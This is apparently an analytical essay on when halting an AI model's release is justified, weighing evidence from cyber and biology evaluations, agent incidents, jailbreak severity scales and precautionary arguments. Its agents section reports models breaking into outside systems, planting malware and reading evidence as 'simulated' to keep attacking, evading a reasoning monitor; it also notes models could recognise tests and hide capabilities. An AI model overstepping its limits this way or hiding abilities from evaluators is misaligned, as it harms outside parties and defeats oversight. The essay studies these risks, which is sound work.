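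*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which models started with a network connection but no login details. They had to gain administrator control over the part of the network used for research, without advice from AISI on how to do it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about two months later, and the time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

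AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "critical" rating for both models. A model qualifies for that rating if it meets either of two conditions. One is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal, which is close to what AISI observed. The other is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many real critical systems, which a simulation can't establish.

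Several test conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection software, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding to them.
- AISI had turned off a set of Windows security features because they worked badly in the simulation.
- An error in the router's setup let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones.

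The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or legacy systems. This could bias the result either way, since cloud security tools would hinder an attacker but careless users and forgotten machines would help. AISI noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is the most important link in the water example.

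A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets but could not break into fully hardened ones. The two evaluations may have used "hardened" for different levels of protection. Even so, a reader who knew only the AISI result would probably overestimate what GPT-6 Astra can do against the best-defended networks.

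The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol shows a large capability gain over OpenAI's previous model. It doesn't show what the Astra models add beyond other developers' best models, a comparison AISI plans to make later. Any lead is also temporary. AISI found earlier that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap held, a model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills would become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027. But AISI cautioned that its finding does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

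The evidence that people would use such help is stronger. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, in several sectors. The agency added that the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses and largely relied on cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. Willing attackers therefore exist, but these did not need the skills AISI measured, and halting an Astra model would not have stopped those who used open models.

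For the safeguard link, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts suspicious ones, so the refusal rate alone does not show how often an attacker would succeed.

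None of these tests included an attack on anything like a pump or a power grid. An attacker who controlled a company's research network could expose valuable secrets, but causing a catastrophe would require further steps, such as damaging machinery faster than its operators could respond. Asking an engineer who knows the plant is a better way to judge those steps than testing the model.

### Biological weapons

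A common fear is that a chatbot could guide someone with no training through the laboratory work needed to make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this pathway in a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. One group of 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

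For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. The models seemed to help with parts of the work. Of those with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the group with models also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

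Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to a model multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of that time may therefore have somewhat reduced novices' chance of success, had no effect on it or doubled it, but they probably did not triple it.

So few people finished that the trial was too small to support a stronger conclusion. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The main result is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference, though it counts against the idea that they made the work easy.

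Judging by the researchers' records, the help was limited for two reasons. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups also rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Newer models may make fewer factual errors, but a model that communicates mainly in text would still have trouble teaching manual skills.

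Hong and colleagues tested only whether a model improves a novice's laboratory skill. They provided an equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without raising suspicion. Participants practised separate steps, some of them simplified, rather than carrying out one continuous project. The models ran without safety classifiers. These conditions made the novices' task easier than an attacker's would be, so their low completion rate is somewhat reassuring about models of that generation.

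These results offer little reassurance about models released well after mid-2025. The trial ended almost ten months before Anthropic released Fable 5, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. They also did not study trained biologists, who could recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. A developer deciding about a model in December 2026 would learn much more from a larger trial of current models with separate groups of novices and people with laboratory training.

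Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases are evidence that some people try, but they do not establish that any of them could have made a weapon, let alone spread a disease. No trial could ethically test that final step, so evidence about it has to come from past attacks, studies of natural outbreaks and the judgement of specialists.

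### Agents that act outside their limits

An AI agent can cause harm that no person intends. A pathway to such harm has to explain why the model would exceed its instructions and how it could. The best evidence on this comes from real incidents. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left the exercise connected.

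Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real systems for part of a simulation. It changed its view after studying three of the four in depth. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software into a public collection of programs, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic's researchers re-ran the model from points in the middle of the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it generally kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and had pursued their task recklessly.

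In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The company was cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic also searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious. A useful estimate of the risk would count only the occasions when a model could leave its permitted area and had a reason to, such as a task with no legitimate solution. Dividing the four cases by all 481 million records would not measure that risk, because in most of those records the model had no internet access and so could not attack anyone.

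The incidents show that a model can overstep and affect real systems, but whether this could lead to a catastrophe remains untested. Each model worked alone on its assigned task and did not try to hide what it had done. The tasks also called for hacking, which ordinary users do not usually request. Anyone arguing that this pathway could lead to a lasting loss of control would have to explain how an agent could keep going after people noticed and tried to stop it.

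The exercises ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses on its public products. When the company later tested those safeguards on the three main incidents, it found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three. A different monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. A developer who counts these as two separate barriers should check whether the same bad argument could cause both to fail.

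Anthropic was assessing its own models, but it has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate independently. In simulations, AISI, an outside evaluator, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had reported that the same model respected security boundaries better than its predecessor. Both findings can be true if they come from different situations, so good behaviour in one kind of task is weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

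Anthropic's incidents happened during tests of the kind it runs before releasing a model, so withholding a model from the public would not have prevented them. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have, and isolation is far less disruptive than a halt. Someone who cites these incidents as a reason to stop a public release needs to describe a separate pathway to harm that starts with a user's task and gets past the safeguards on the public version.

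### How serious is a jailbreak?

AISI, Hong and colleagues, and Anthropic all studied models without their usual safeguards, so their results provide little evidence about how often a safeguard would fail in public use. Finding a jailbreak also does not show how much danger it adds. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic and its partners began drafting a common scale meant to measure that danger, and their June 2026 outline had four criteria.

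| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up the work even of experts |
| Breadth | The technique works for one narrow purpose | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

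Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from the jailbreak. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability indicate how soon it could lead to a real attack and how many people could carry one out.

The outline included no rule for combining the four scores, and the choice of rule can change the verdict. An average would give a moderately serious rating to a jailbreak that is famous and works on the first try but unlocks only what a free model already offers, even though it adds almost no danger. It makes more sense to give a low rating to any jailbreak with no capability gain, whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique for Fable 5 would have received a low rating under that rule.

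In July Anthropic published an early draft of the scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational only) to CJS-4 (critical), according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026). The Forum's system grades capability gain, scope and ease of use, and resembles CVSS, the standard system for scoring software flaws. A shared industry standard is harder for one company to skew in its own favour, but the Forum's members all sell products that a high score could take off the market.

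A high score shows that the safeguard link is weak and that the model adds something beyond it, but not that anyone intends to attack or that an attack would cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, in which case the company would immediately start deploying countermeasures. That rule is reasonable for emergencies, but acting only then would be too late to prevent the first such attack.

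### Detailed stories and long lists

Writing out a pathway makes it easier to check, but it can also make the danger seem likelier than it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in a 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In 1982 they asked professional forecasters to estimate the chance of events in the following year. One group gave a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union a 0.14% chance on average. Another group gave a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break a 0.47% chance. The combination cannot be likelier than the break alone, because it includes the break. But the invasion provides a reason for the break, which makes it easier to imagine.

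A harm pathway has the same structure, since each added link makes the story more coherent but less probable. The water table has five links, excluding the last row, which concerns the halt. If each link has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the whole pathway has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵). At 80% per link, the chance is about 33%. A reader who finds every step plausible could easily estimate a much higher figure.

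People commit the fallacy less often when asked for numbers of cases instead of percentages. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of people committed it when they estimated percentages of men in a health survey, but only 25% did when they estimated how many men out of 100. An adviser could ask how many of 100 groups with the water model would get past its filter, how many of those could reach the controllers, and so on.

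Multiplying probabilities can also make a danger look too small. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 2%, by assuming he had a 50% chance of clearing each of six hurdles. Trump won, which alone does not prove the estimate wrong. But a candidate who clears the early hurdles is usually stronger than people thought, and so more likely to clear the rest. Similarly, a group skilled enough to defeat the water model's filter is probably better than most at reaching the controllers. If the first link has a 50% chance of holding and each later one has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have held, the total is about 20%, more than six times the earlier figure.

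The risks from separate pathways also add up. If a model creates ten independent pathways to catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so the chance of at least one is almost 10%. A committee that considered each pathway separately and dismissed it as too unlikely would miss this combined risk.

The pathways are rarely fully independent. If all ten require the same filter to fail, they will tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one falls below 10%. It could be as low as 1% if they always occurred together. Strengthening the shared filter would reduce all ten risks at once, and might cost much less than a halt. The list also has to contain different dangers. If an adviser describes one 1% pathway in ten ways, changing only the city or the make of pump, the total risk is still 1%.

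The total should include only pathways that the halt would block. If three of the ten begin with the developer's own tests, as Anthropic's incidents did, withdrawing the model from the public would not block them. The case for withdrawal then depends on the other seven, which together have about a 7% chance of producing at least one catastrophe.

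## What is the case for stopping?

A harm pathway is an account of how a deployment could lead to a catastrophe. Someone who wants to stop the deployment must also argue that this danger justifies giving up the model's benefits.

### Delay and irreversible harm

A company that withholds a safe model by mistake can release it next month and still give users most of what they missed, but it can't undo mass deaths caused by a model it released. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes this argument about advanced AI in general in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He thinks it may be better to slow down and "find the cure for cancer a bit later" than to risk everyone dying.

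But delay can also cause irreversible harm. Cancer patients may die before a delayed cure arrives, and a city may lose its water because engineers without the model missed a flaw. Since wrongly stopping and wrongly deploying can both kill people, irreversibility alone does not favour stopping.

The argument is stronger when the harm would destroy people's ability to recover. People can learn from a needless delay, or even a severe cyberattack, and protect themselves better afterward, but they could not do so after human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. The argument therefore supports a halt over loss of control more strongly than a halt over an attack on a single city's pumps.

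The argument also assumes the halt is short. OpenAI's customers waited at most seven weeks longer for an improved Astra, which is a small loss if GPT-6.1 Astra was dangerous. A short halt can also leave time for a decisive test. But if a halt lasts until the developer proves something nobody knows how to prove, the benefits may never arrive.

### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) opens by asking you to imagine riding in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would refuse, and Häggström thinks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had even more reason not to release GPT-5.

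Häggström names three differences between the driver's case and Altman's, and believes that all three strengthen the duty of restraint. First, nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe. Second, the stakes are much larger on both sides, since GPT-5 might do a great deal of good but might also kill eight billion people if it escaped human control. Third, the driver asks the passengers, whereas Altman asked few people or none.

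The taxi example is persuasive partly because it fixes the risk at 1% and the benefit at five minutes. An unknown risk might be higher than 1%, but it might also be a million times lower. A reader who thinks GPT-5 had almost no chance of taking over the world and would help doctors save lives can refuse the driver and still approve the release. The example shows that a small benefit does not justify a 1% risk of death, but it does not show that GPT-5 carried a risk of that size.

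OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no catastrophe followed. Häggström argues that a safe outcome does not prove the decision was sound. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead anyway. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people who approved the test did not. Häggström compares the physicists' report with OpenAI's 2023 account of GPT-4. The company judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, called for more research, and released it.

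### A one-in-a-million chance of extinction

Every release carries some risk. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global disaster, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. He would not object to GPT-5 if its chance of ending civilisation were 10⁻³⁰. It is hard to say how much higher the chance could be before a release became unacceptable.

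He considers a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths (8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶), which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". This figure is an average over possible outcomes, since the release kills nobody in this way in almost all of them and kills everyone in the rest.

Häggström hesitates to rely on this calculation because it resembles Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost, however small the chance of receiving it. By the same reasoning, anyone could block any project by naming a large enough harm. The problem gets worse if the calculation includes future people. If 10¹⁶ people will live on Earth in the future, as one estimate has it, a one-in-a-million risk means ten billion expected deaths. Some estimates of the future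 population are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ risk means trillions of expected deaths, and by that standard nobody could justify crossing a street. Häggström concludes that 8,000 expected deaths deserve very serious weight, but he does not say that they alone rule out the release, or how large a benefit would justify it.

The same arithmetic can support a release. If a model carried a one-in-a-million risk and would save 20,000 lives through better medicine, then by a simple count, releasing it would lead to fewer expected deaths than stopping it.

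Bengio responds to the comparison with Pascal that the probabilities are not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction at 5%. But that figure is for AI as a whole, and a single release would carry only part of the risk. If 500 releases shared it equally, each would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, which amounts to roughly 800,000 expected deaths per release.

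A chance of 1 in 10,000 is large enough to take seriously without relying on a Pascalian argument. Even Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and leading critic of precautionary regulation, writes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths "deserves extremely serious attention". The 5% estimate is the weak point because it comes from researchers' intuitions. Bengio calls such polls an important signal but does not think they are enough to settle policy. The polls also don't indicate which releases carry the risk, and a small chatbot update should be assigned less of it than the first model that can run an AI company's research.

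### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?*, written in February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. The name refers to the scholar in German legend who sells his soul for knowledge. Aaronson confessed that his own parameter "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

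Häggström describes the parameter more broadly, as the extinction risk below which Aaronson would not halt AI development. Aaronson himself describes it as the risk he would accept in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. A new chatbot that writes better code does not provide those answers, so someone could accept a 2% risk for them, as he does, and still refuse anything like that risk for GPT-5.

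Häggström himself warns against applying the parameter to each release separately. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably also acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The risks add up over releases as they do over separate pathways. If each release has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in *n* releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2% per release, that chance exceeds one half by the 35th release.

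| Risk per release | Total risk after 35 releases | Releases until catastrophe is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51% | 35 |
| 1% | 30% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 3.4% | 693 |
| One in a million | 0.0035% | About 693,000 |

Keeping the total risk from 35 releases to 2% would limit each release to a risk of about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. A developer cannot enforce the 2% limit alone because its rivals' releases add to the same total.

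#### Are the releases independent?

The table's figures are calculated as if the releases were independent, like repeated throws of a die. The calculation strictly requires only that each release carry the same risk if all the earlier ones have gone well, but even that is unlikely, for several reasons.

Each release without a catastrophe is evidence that the models are harmless, which lowers the estimated risk of later releases. Suppose there is an even chance that models of this kind are harmless and an even chance that each release carries a 4% risk. The average risk of the first release is 2%. If it stayed at 2% for every release, the total risk over 35 releases would be 51%, but with this evidence taken into account it is 38%. In the extreme case, where dangerous models would cause a catastrophe at the first opportunity, the total never rises above the risk of the first release.

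Later models are also more capable than earlier ones, which raises the risk. GPT-4 lacked GPT-6 Astra's ability to break into a protected network, so its safe record is poor evidence that Astra is safe. But many releases are minor updates or roughly match a rival's model that people can already use, and these may add almost nothing to the total risk.

Aaronson argues in *AI safety* that people could presumably recognise a slightly dangerous AI before it was too late, so the case for an urgent pause depends on the possibility of a "sharp turn", in which an existential risk appears suddenly from one version to the next. If danger grows gradually, developers can stop when they see it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and the risks of later releases will not accumulate as they do in the formula. If there is a sharp turn, most releases will be nearly harmless and one will be extremely dangerous,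 and developers will not be able to identify it from the safe record of earlier releases.

The figure of 35 releases is therefore only an illustration, but the objection to a fixed allowance still holds. A limit that looks modest for one model can permit a very large total across many models unless someone tracks that total.

### Consent

The taxi driver asks before risking anyone's life. Häggström at first finds it plausible that Altman would also need his informed consent, as a surgeon needs a patient's. But nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe the way a patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else's.

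Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to explain why the medical rule of informed consent does not carry over to projects that affect many people. If every affected person had a veto, one refusal would stop any such project, and the technological progress that has made societies rich would end. If a majority could overrule a person who refused, that person would bear a risk they had not agreed to, and Hansson would not call that informed consent.

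A universal veto would not clearly favour stopping either, because hospitals that depend on a model could refuse to let the government withdraw it. Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power and cars, and what right anyone would have to take AI away from people who now have it. His examples count against a general rule that inventors need everyone's permission, but they are weaker against a rule limited to extinction risks, because nobody thought the printing press might kill everyone.

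Häggström would replace individual consent with democratic consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He wrote in 2025 that neither condition was met. A country cannot hold an election before each release, but voters could authorise a public body to decide on individual deployments for them. People in other countries would still have no vote.

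In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that reasonable people differ in how much weight they give to bad outcomes compared with good ones. In her view, if we must choose for people without knowing their attitude to risk, and cannot ask them, we should presume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be.

Such caution can change a decision about a model. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of catastrophe, and people value its benefits at 1, a catastrophe at −90 and no release at 0. The ordinary expected value of the release is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 90, or 0.09, which is slightly better than no release. In one of Buchak's examples, a cautious person weights the best outcome by the square of its probability. The benefits then get a weight of about 0.98 (0.99²), which leaves 0.02 for the catastrophe. The release is now worth about −0.8, so that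 person would not approve it.

In this example, caution roughly doubles the weight of the catastrophe. If the benefits were worth 2 instead of 1, an equally cautious person would approve the release. Buchak's approach therefore supports stopping in more cases than a simple expected value calculation does, but it still includes what people lose when a release is stopped.

She adds that caution matters less when people can repeat a gamble many times, because the wins and losses tend to average out. This doesn't apply to a series of releases if the feared loss is extinction, because there would be no later releases to make up for it.

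### Who should have to show what?

Häggström believes the risk from AI development is already well above 10%. He accepts that others can dispute this estimate, but insists that developers should have to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small, rather than anyone having to prove him right.

Placing the burden of proof on the developer rests first on a moral claim about anyone who puts others in danger, separate from the standards of proof a court would apply. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds a practical reason, taken from Judge Weeramantry's dissent at the International Court of Justice. When New Zealand tried to reopen its case against France over nuclear tests, he argued that the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it. An AI developer likewise has the model, the test results and the usage logs, while outsiders often have only what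 the company publishes. The legal scholar Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), defends shifting the burden partly because it makes firms research the risks of their products. If outsiders had to prove the danger, a firm could benefit from not doing that research.

The obvious objection is that nobody can prove a model is not dangerous, and Häggström offers some of the best arguments for it. Besides the familiar problem that tests cannot cover every situation a model will encounter in use, he warns that a sufficiently clever model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Testers also have to interact with the model, so one that was dangerously good at manipulating people could manipulate them.

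Even a well-defined test must be very large to establish that failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a filter fails less than once in a million attempts, a tester would need about three million independent attempts with no failures. Passing them all would still not rule out an untried method that works, because attackers do not choose their attempts at random.

If tests cannot demonstrate safety, a developer of a highly capable model cannot meet Häggström's demand. He accepts this and concludes that it is morally impermissible for companies to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees. His argument supports a general halt, but it is little help in deciding whether GPT-6.1 Astra is worse than the model already in use.

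#### Asking for less than proof

Developers in other dangerous industries often have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This is a lower standard than proof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that if even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe counts, the severity of the risk appears infinite. It suggests addressing this with the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that a company must keep reducing a risk until further steps would cost far more than they are worth. A developer can meet this standard, but there also needs to be a maximum acceptable risk, because a company could take every practicable step and still face a 5% chance of disaster.

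*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a stricter rule for a hypothetical single project to build highly advanced AI. If the technical team cannot make a strong case for safety at a set checkpoint, the project should not go past it, even if the team cannot make the case only because the science is not ready. The proposal cites an earlier policy in which Anthropic acknowledged that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today".

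Safety cases for AI have since made some progress, but within narrow limits. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a Google DeepMind safety case, which claimed that scheming (a model secretly pursuing aims of its own) could not cause severe harm when Google used the model internally. The claim did not cover use by customers, who receive the model without the company's oversight and controls. According to the paper, no known safety case argues that a model is so well aligned with human intentions that it could not cause harm in any setting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists, among unsolved problems, how developers could apply comparable criteria for acceptable risk.

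A developer can meet the burden more easily for a named pathway, because ruling out one step is enough. The company with the water model could show that skilled testers find no more flaws in pump controllers with the model than with free tools. It would not have to show that no attacker exists or that every filter will hold. No such test is possible for dangers that nobody has thought of. The company can still release the model in stages and watch for trouble, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects a duty to demonstrate safety to encourage this approach.

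### The precautionary principle

People who want to stop an uncertain danger often appeal to the precautionary principle, which is roughly "better safe than sorry." It has weak and strong versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists meeting at Wingspread, Wisconsin, went further. They said that people should take precautions against a threat even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof.

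Sunstein accepts the weak version but considers it a truism, since no rational society waits for certainty before it acts. He still finds it useful against people who demand certainty. In a poll he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. For an AI model, the weak version answers the objection that nobody has proved the danger, but it does not settle whether to stop the release.

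Sunstein takes the strong version of the precautionary principle to call for regulation of any possible threat to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He objects that it forbids every option, including regulation. Delaying a new drug, for example, can cause deaths as well as prevent them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic can make a local water system so expensive that people dig private wells, whose water may contain even more arsenic.

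The strong version forbids the company both from leaving the water model online and from withdrawing it, because a city might lose its water either way. Sunstein thinks people miss this conflict because they look at one danger at a time, usually a new or vivid one, and weigh losses more heavily than benefits they never received.

#### Gardiner's restricted rule

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 by limiting when the principle applies. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. On its own, maximin is too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible 15 to avoid the risk of getting 5 rather than 6.

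Gardiner would therefore use maximin only under four conditions, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls:

- The probabilities are unknown or very unreliable.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats under consideration are realistic.

These conditions avoid the paralysis that Sunstein describes, but few deployment decisions meet all of them. Withholding Mythos Preview did not guarantee an acceptable outcome, because Anthropic expected rivals to have similar models within a year, possibly without safeguards. The organisations that wanted to use it to repair their software also cared a great deal about that benefit. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision comes closer to meeting the conditions, because the main loss was a few weeks' wait for a better product. However,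 GPT-6 Astra remained in use with some of the same faults.

The philosopher Daniel Steel also argues, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, that Gardiner's conditions identify the easy cases and give little guidance on the hard ones. Almost any sensible rule recommends a precaution that requires little sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe.

#### Steel's test of consistency

Steel's own answer keeps the precautionary principle but makes its parts adjustable. Neil Manson and other philosophers had already divided it into a harm, a level of knowledge about that harm and a recommended precaution. Steel calls each way of filling in these three parts a version of the principle. He then sets two requirements. Consistency means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions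 that meet the consistency requirement.

The version "if an act might possibly lead to mass deaths, do not do it" fails the test of consistency. Under it, the company must withdraw the water model because an attacker might use it, but must also not withdraw it because engineers might then miss a fatal flaw. A version that requires stronger evidence might be "if tests show that an act gives unskilled attackers the means to shut down a city's water, prevent it". Suppose tests show this for public access, but no comparable evidence shows that restricting access would do the same. This version then supports a restriction without also forbidding it. If a limited release to utilities would keep the model from attackers as well as a full withdrawal would, efficiency favours the limited release, because the engineers keep their tool.

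Ignoring all dangers below a fixed standard of evidence doesn't reliably remove the contradiction, because, as Steel points out, it returns whenever the harm from the precaution meets the same standard. If tests also showed that utilities without the model would miss flaws that unskilled attackers could find with existing tools, the second version would forbid the restriction too. The company would then have to look for a less harmful safeguard or a narrower version of the principle, and to choose well between them it would need to know how much harm the halt would do.

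## What does stopping cost, and who pays?

The direct loss from a halt depends on what people can use instead. If the company withdraws its water model and engineers switch to one that finds 90% as many flaws, they lose a tenth of the benefit and the time it takes to switch. If no other model comes close, they lose almost all of the benefit. The total loss grows with the number of users and the length of the halt.

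The gap between a model and its best substitute also limits what an attacker gains from it. If a model is barely better than its rivals, there is usually less danger in keeping it online and less to lose by withdrawing it, so a wrong decision either way does less harm.

### What users lost in June 2026

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 only three days after its public release, and the company's other models stayed online. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026), a note for business customers, concludes that this limited the immediate impact on organisations.

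Security professionals still objected. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. SC Media counted 126 signatories, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". It also called the models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and named others, including a Chinese one, that could do what had alarmed the government.

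Zack Korman, cofounder of an AI security company, objected that the letter's statements contradict each other. The statements can both be true if the suspended models were somewhat better than the alternatives, but then defenders lost only that improvement. Korman also pointed out that most defenders never had access to Mythos.

In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, said the halt gave companies with early access to Mythos less time to prepare before attackers get similar tools. These companies had been using the model to find flaws and try out new defences. Cloudflare, for example, had tested it on live code in critical parts of its network. The model could combine minor bugs and write code to check whether an attacker could exploit them.

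A 19-day interruption matters more when people can quickly repair the flaws the model finds. Open-source maintainers were already overloaded, so new reports would mostly have lengthened their queue. A company that checks its own code and repairs flaws as it finds them would have lost more.

Doctors and biologists lost very little from the June halt, because Fable 5 was barely usable for their work at the time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker one. In August it narrowed the filter, which reduced these diversions by about 85% and let Fable 5 answer everyday health questions and help with more clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so drug developers could not rely on Fable 5. Patients and doctors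 would have lost more from a halt in September than they did from the one in June.

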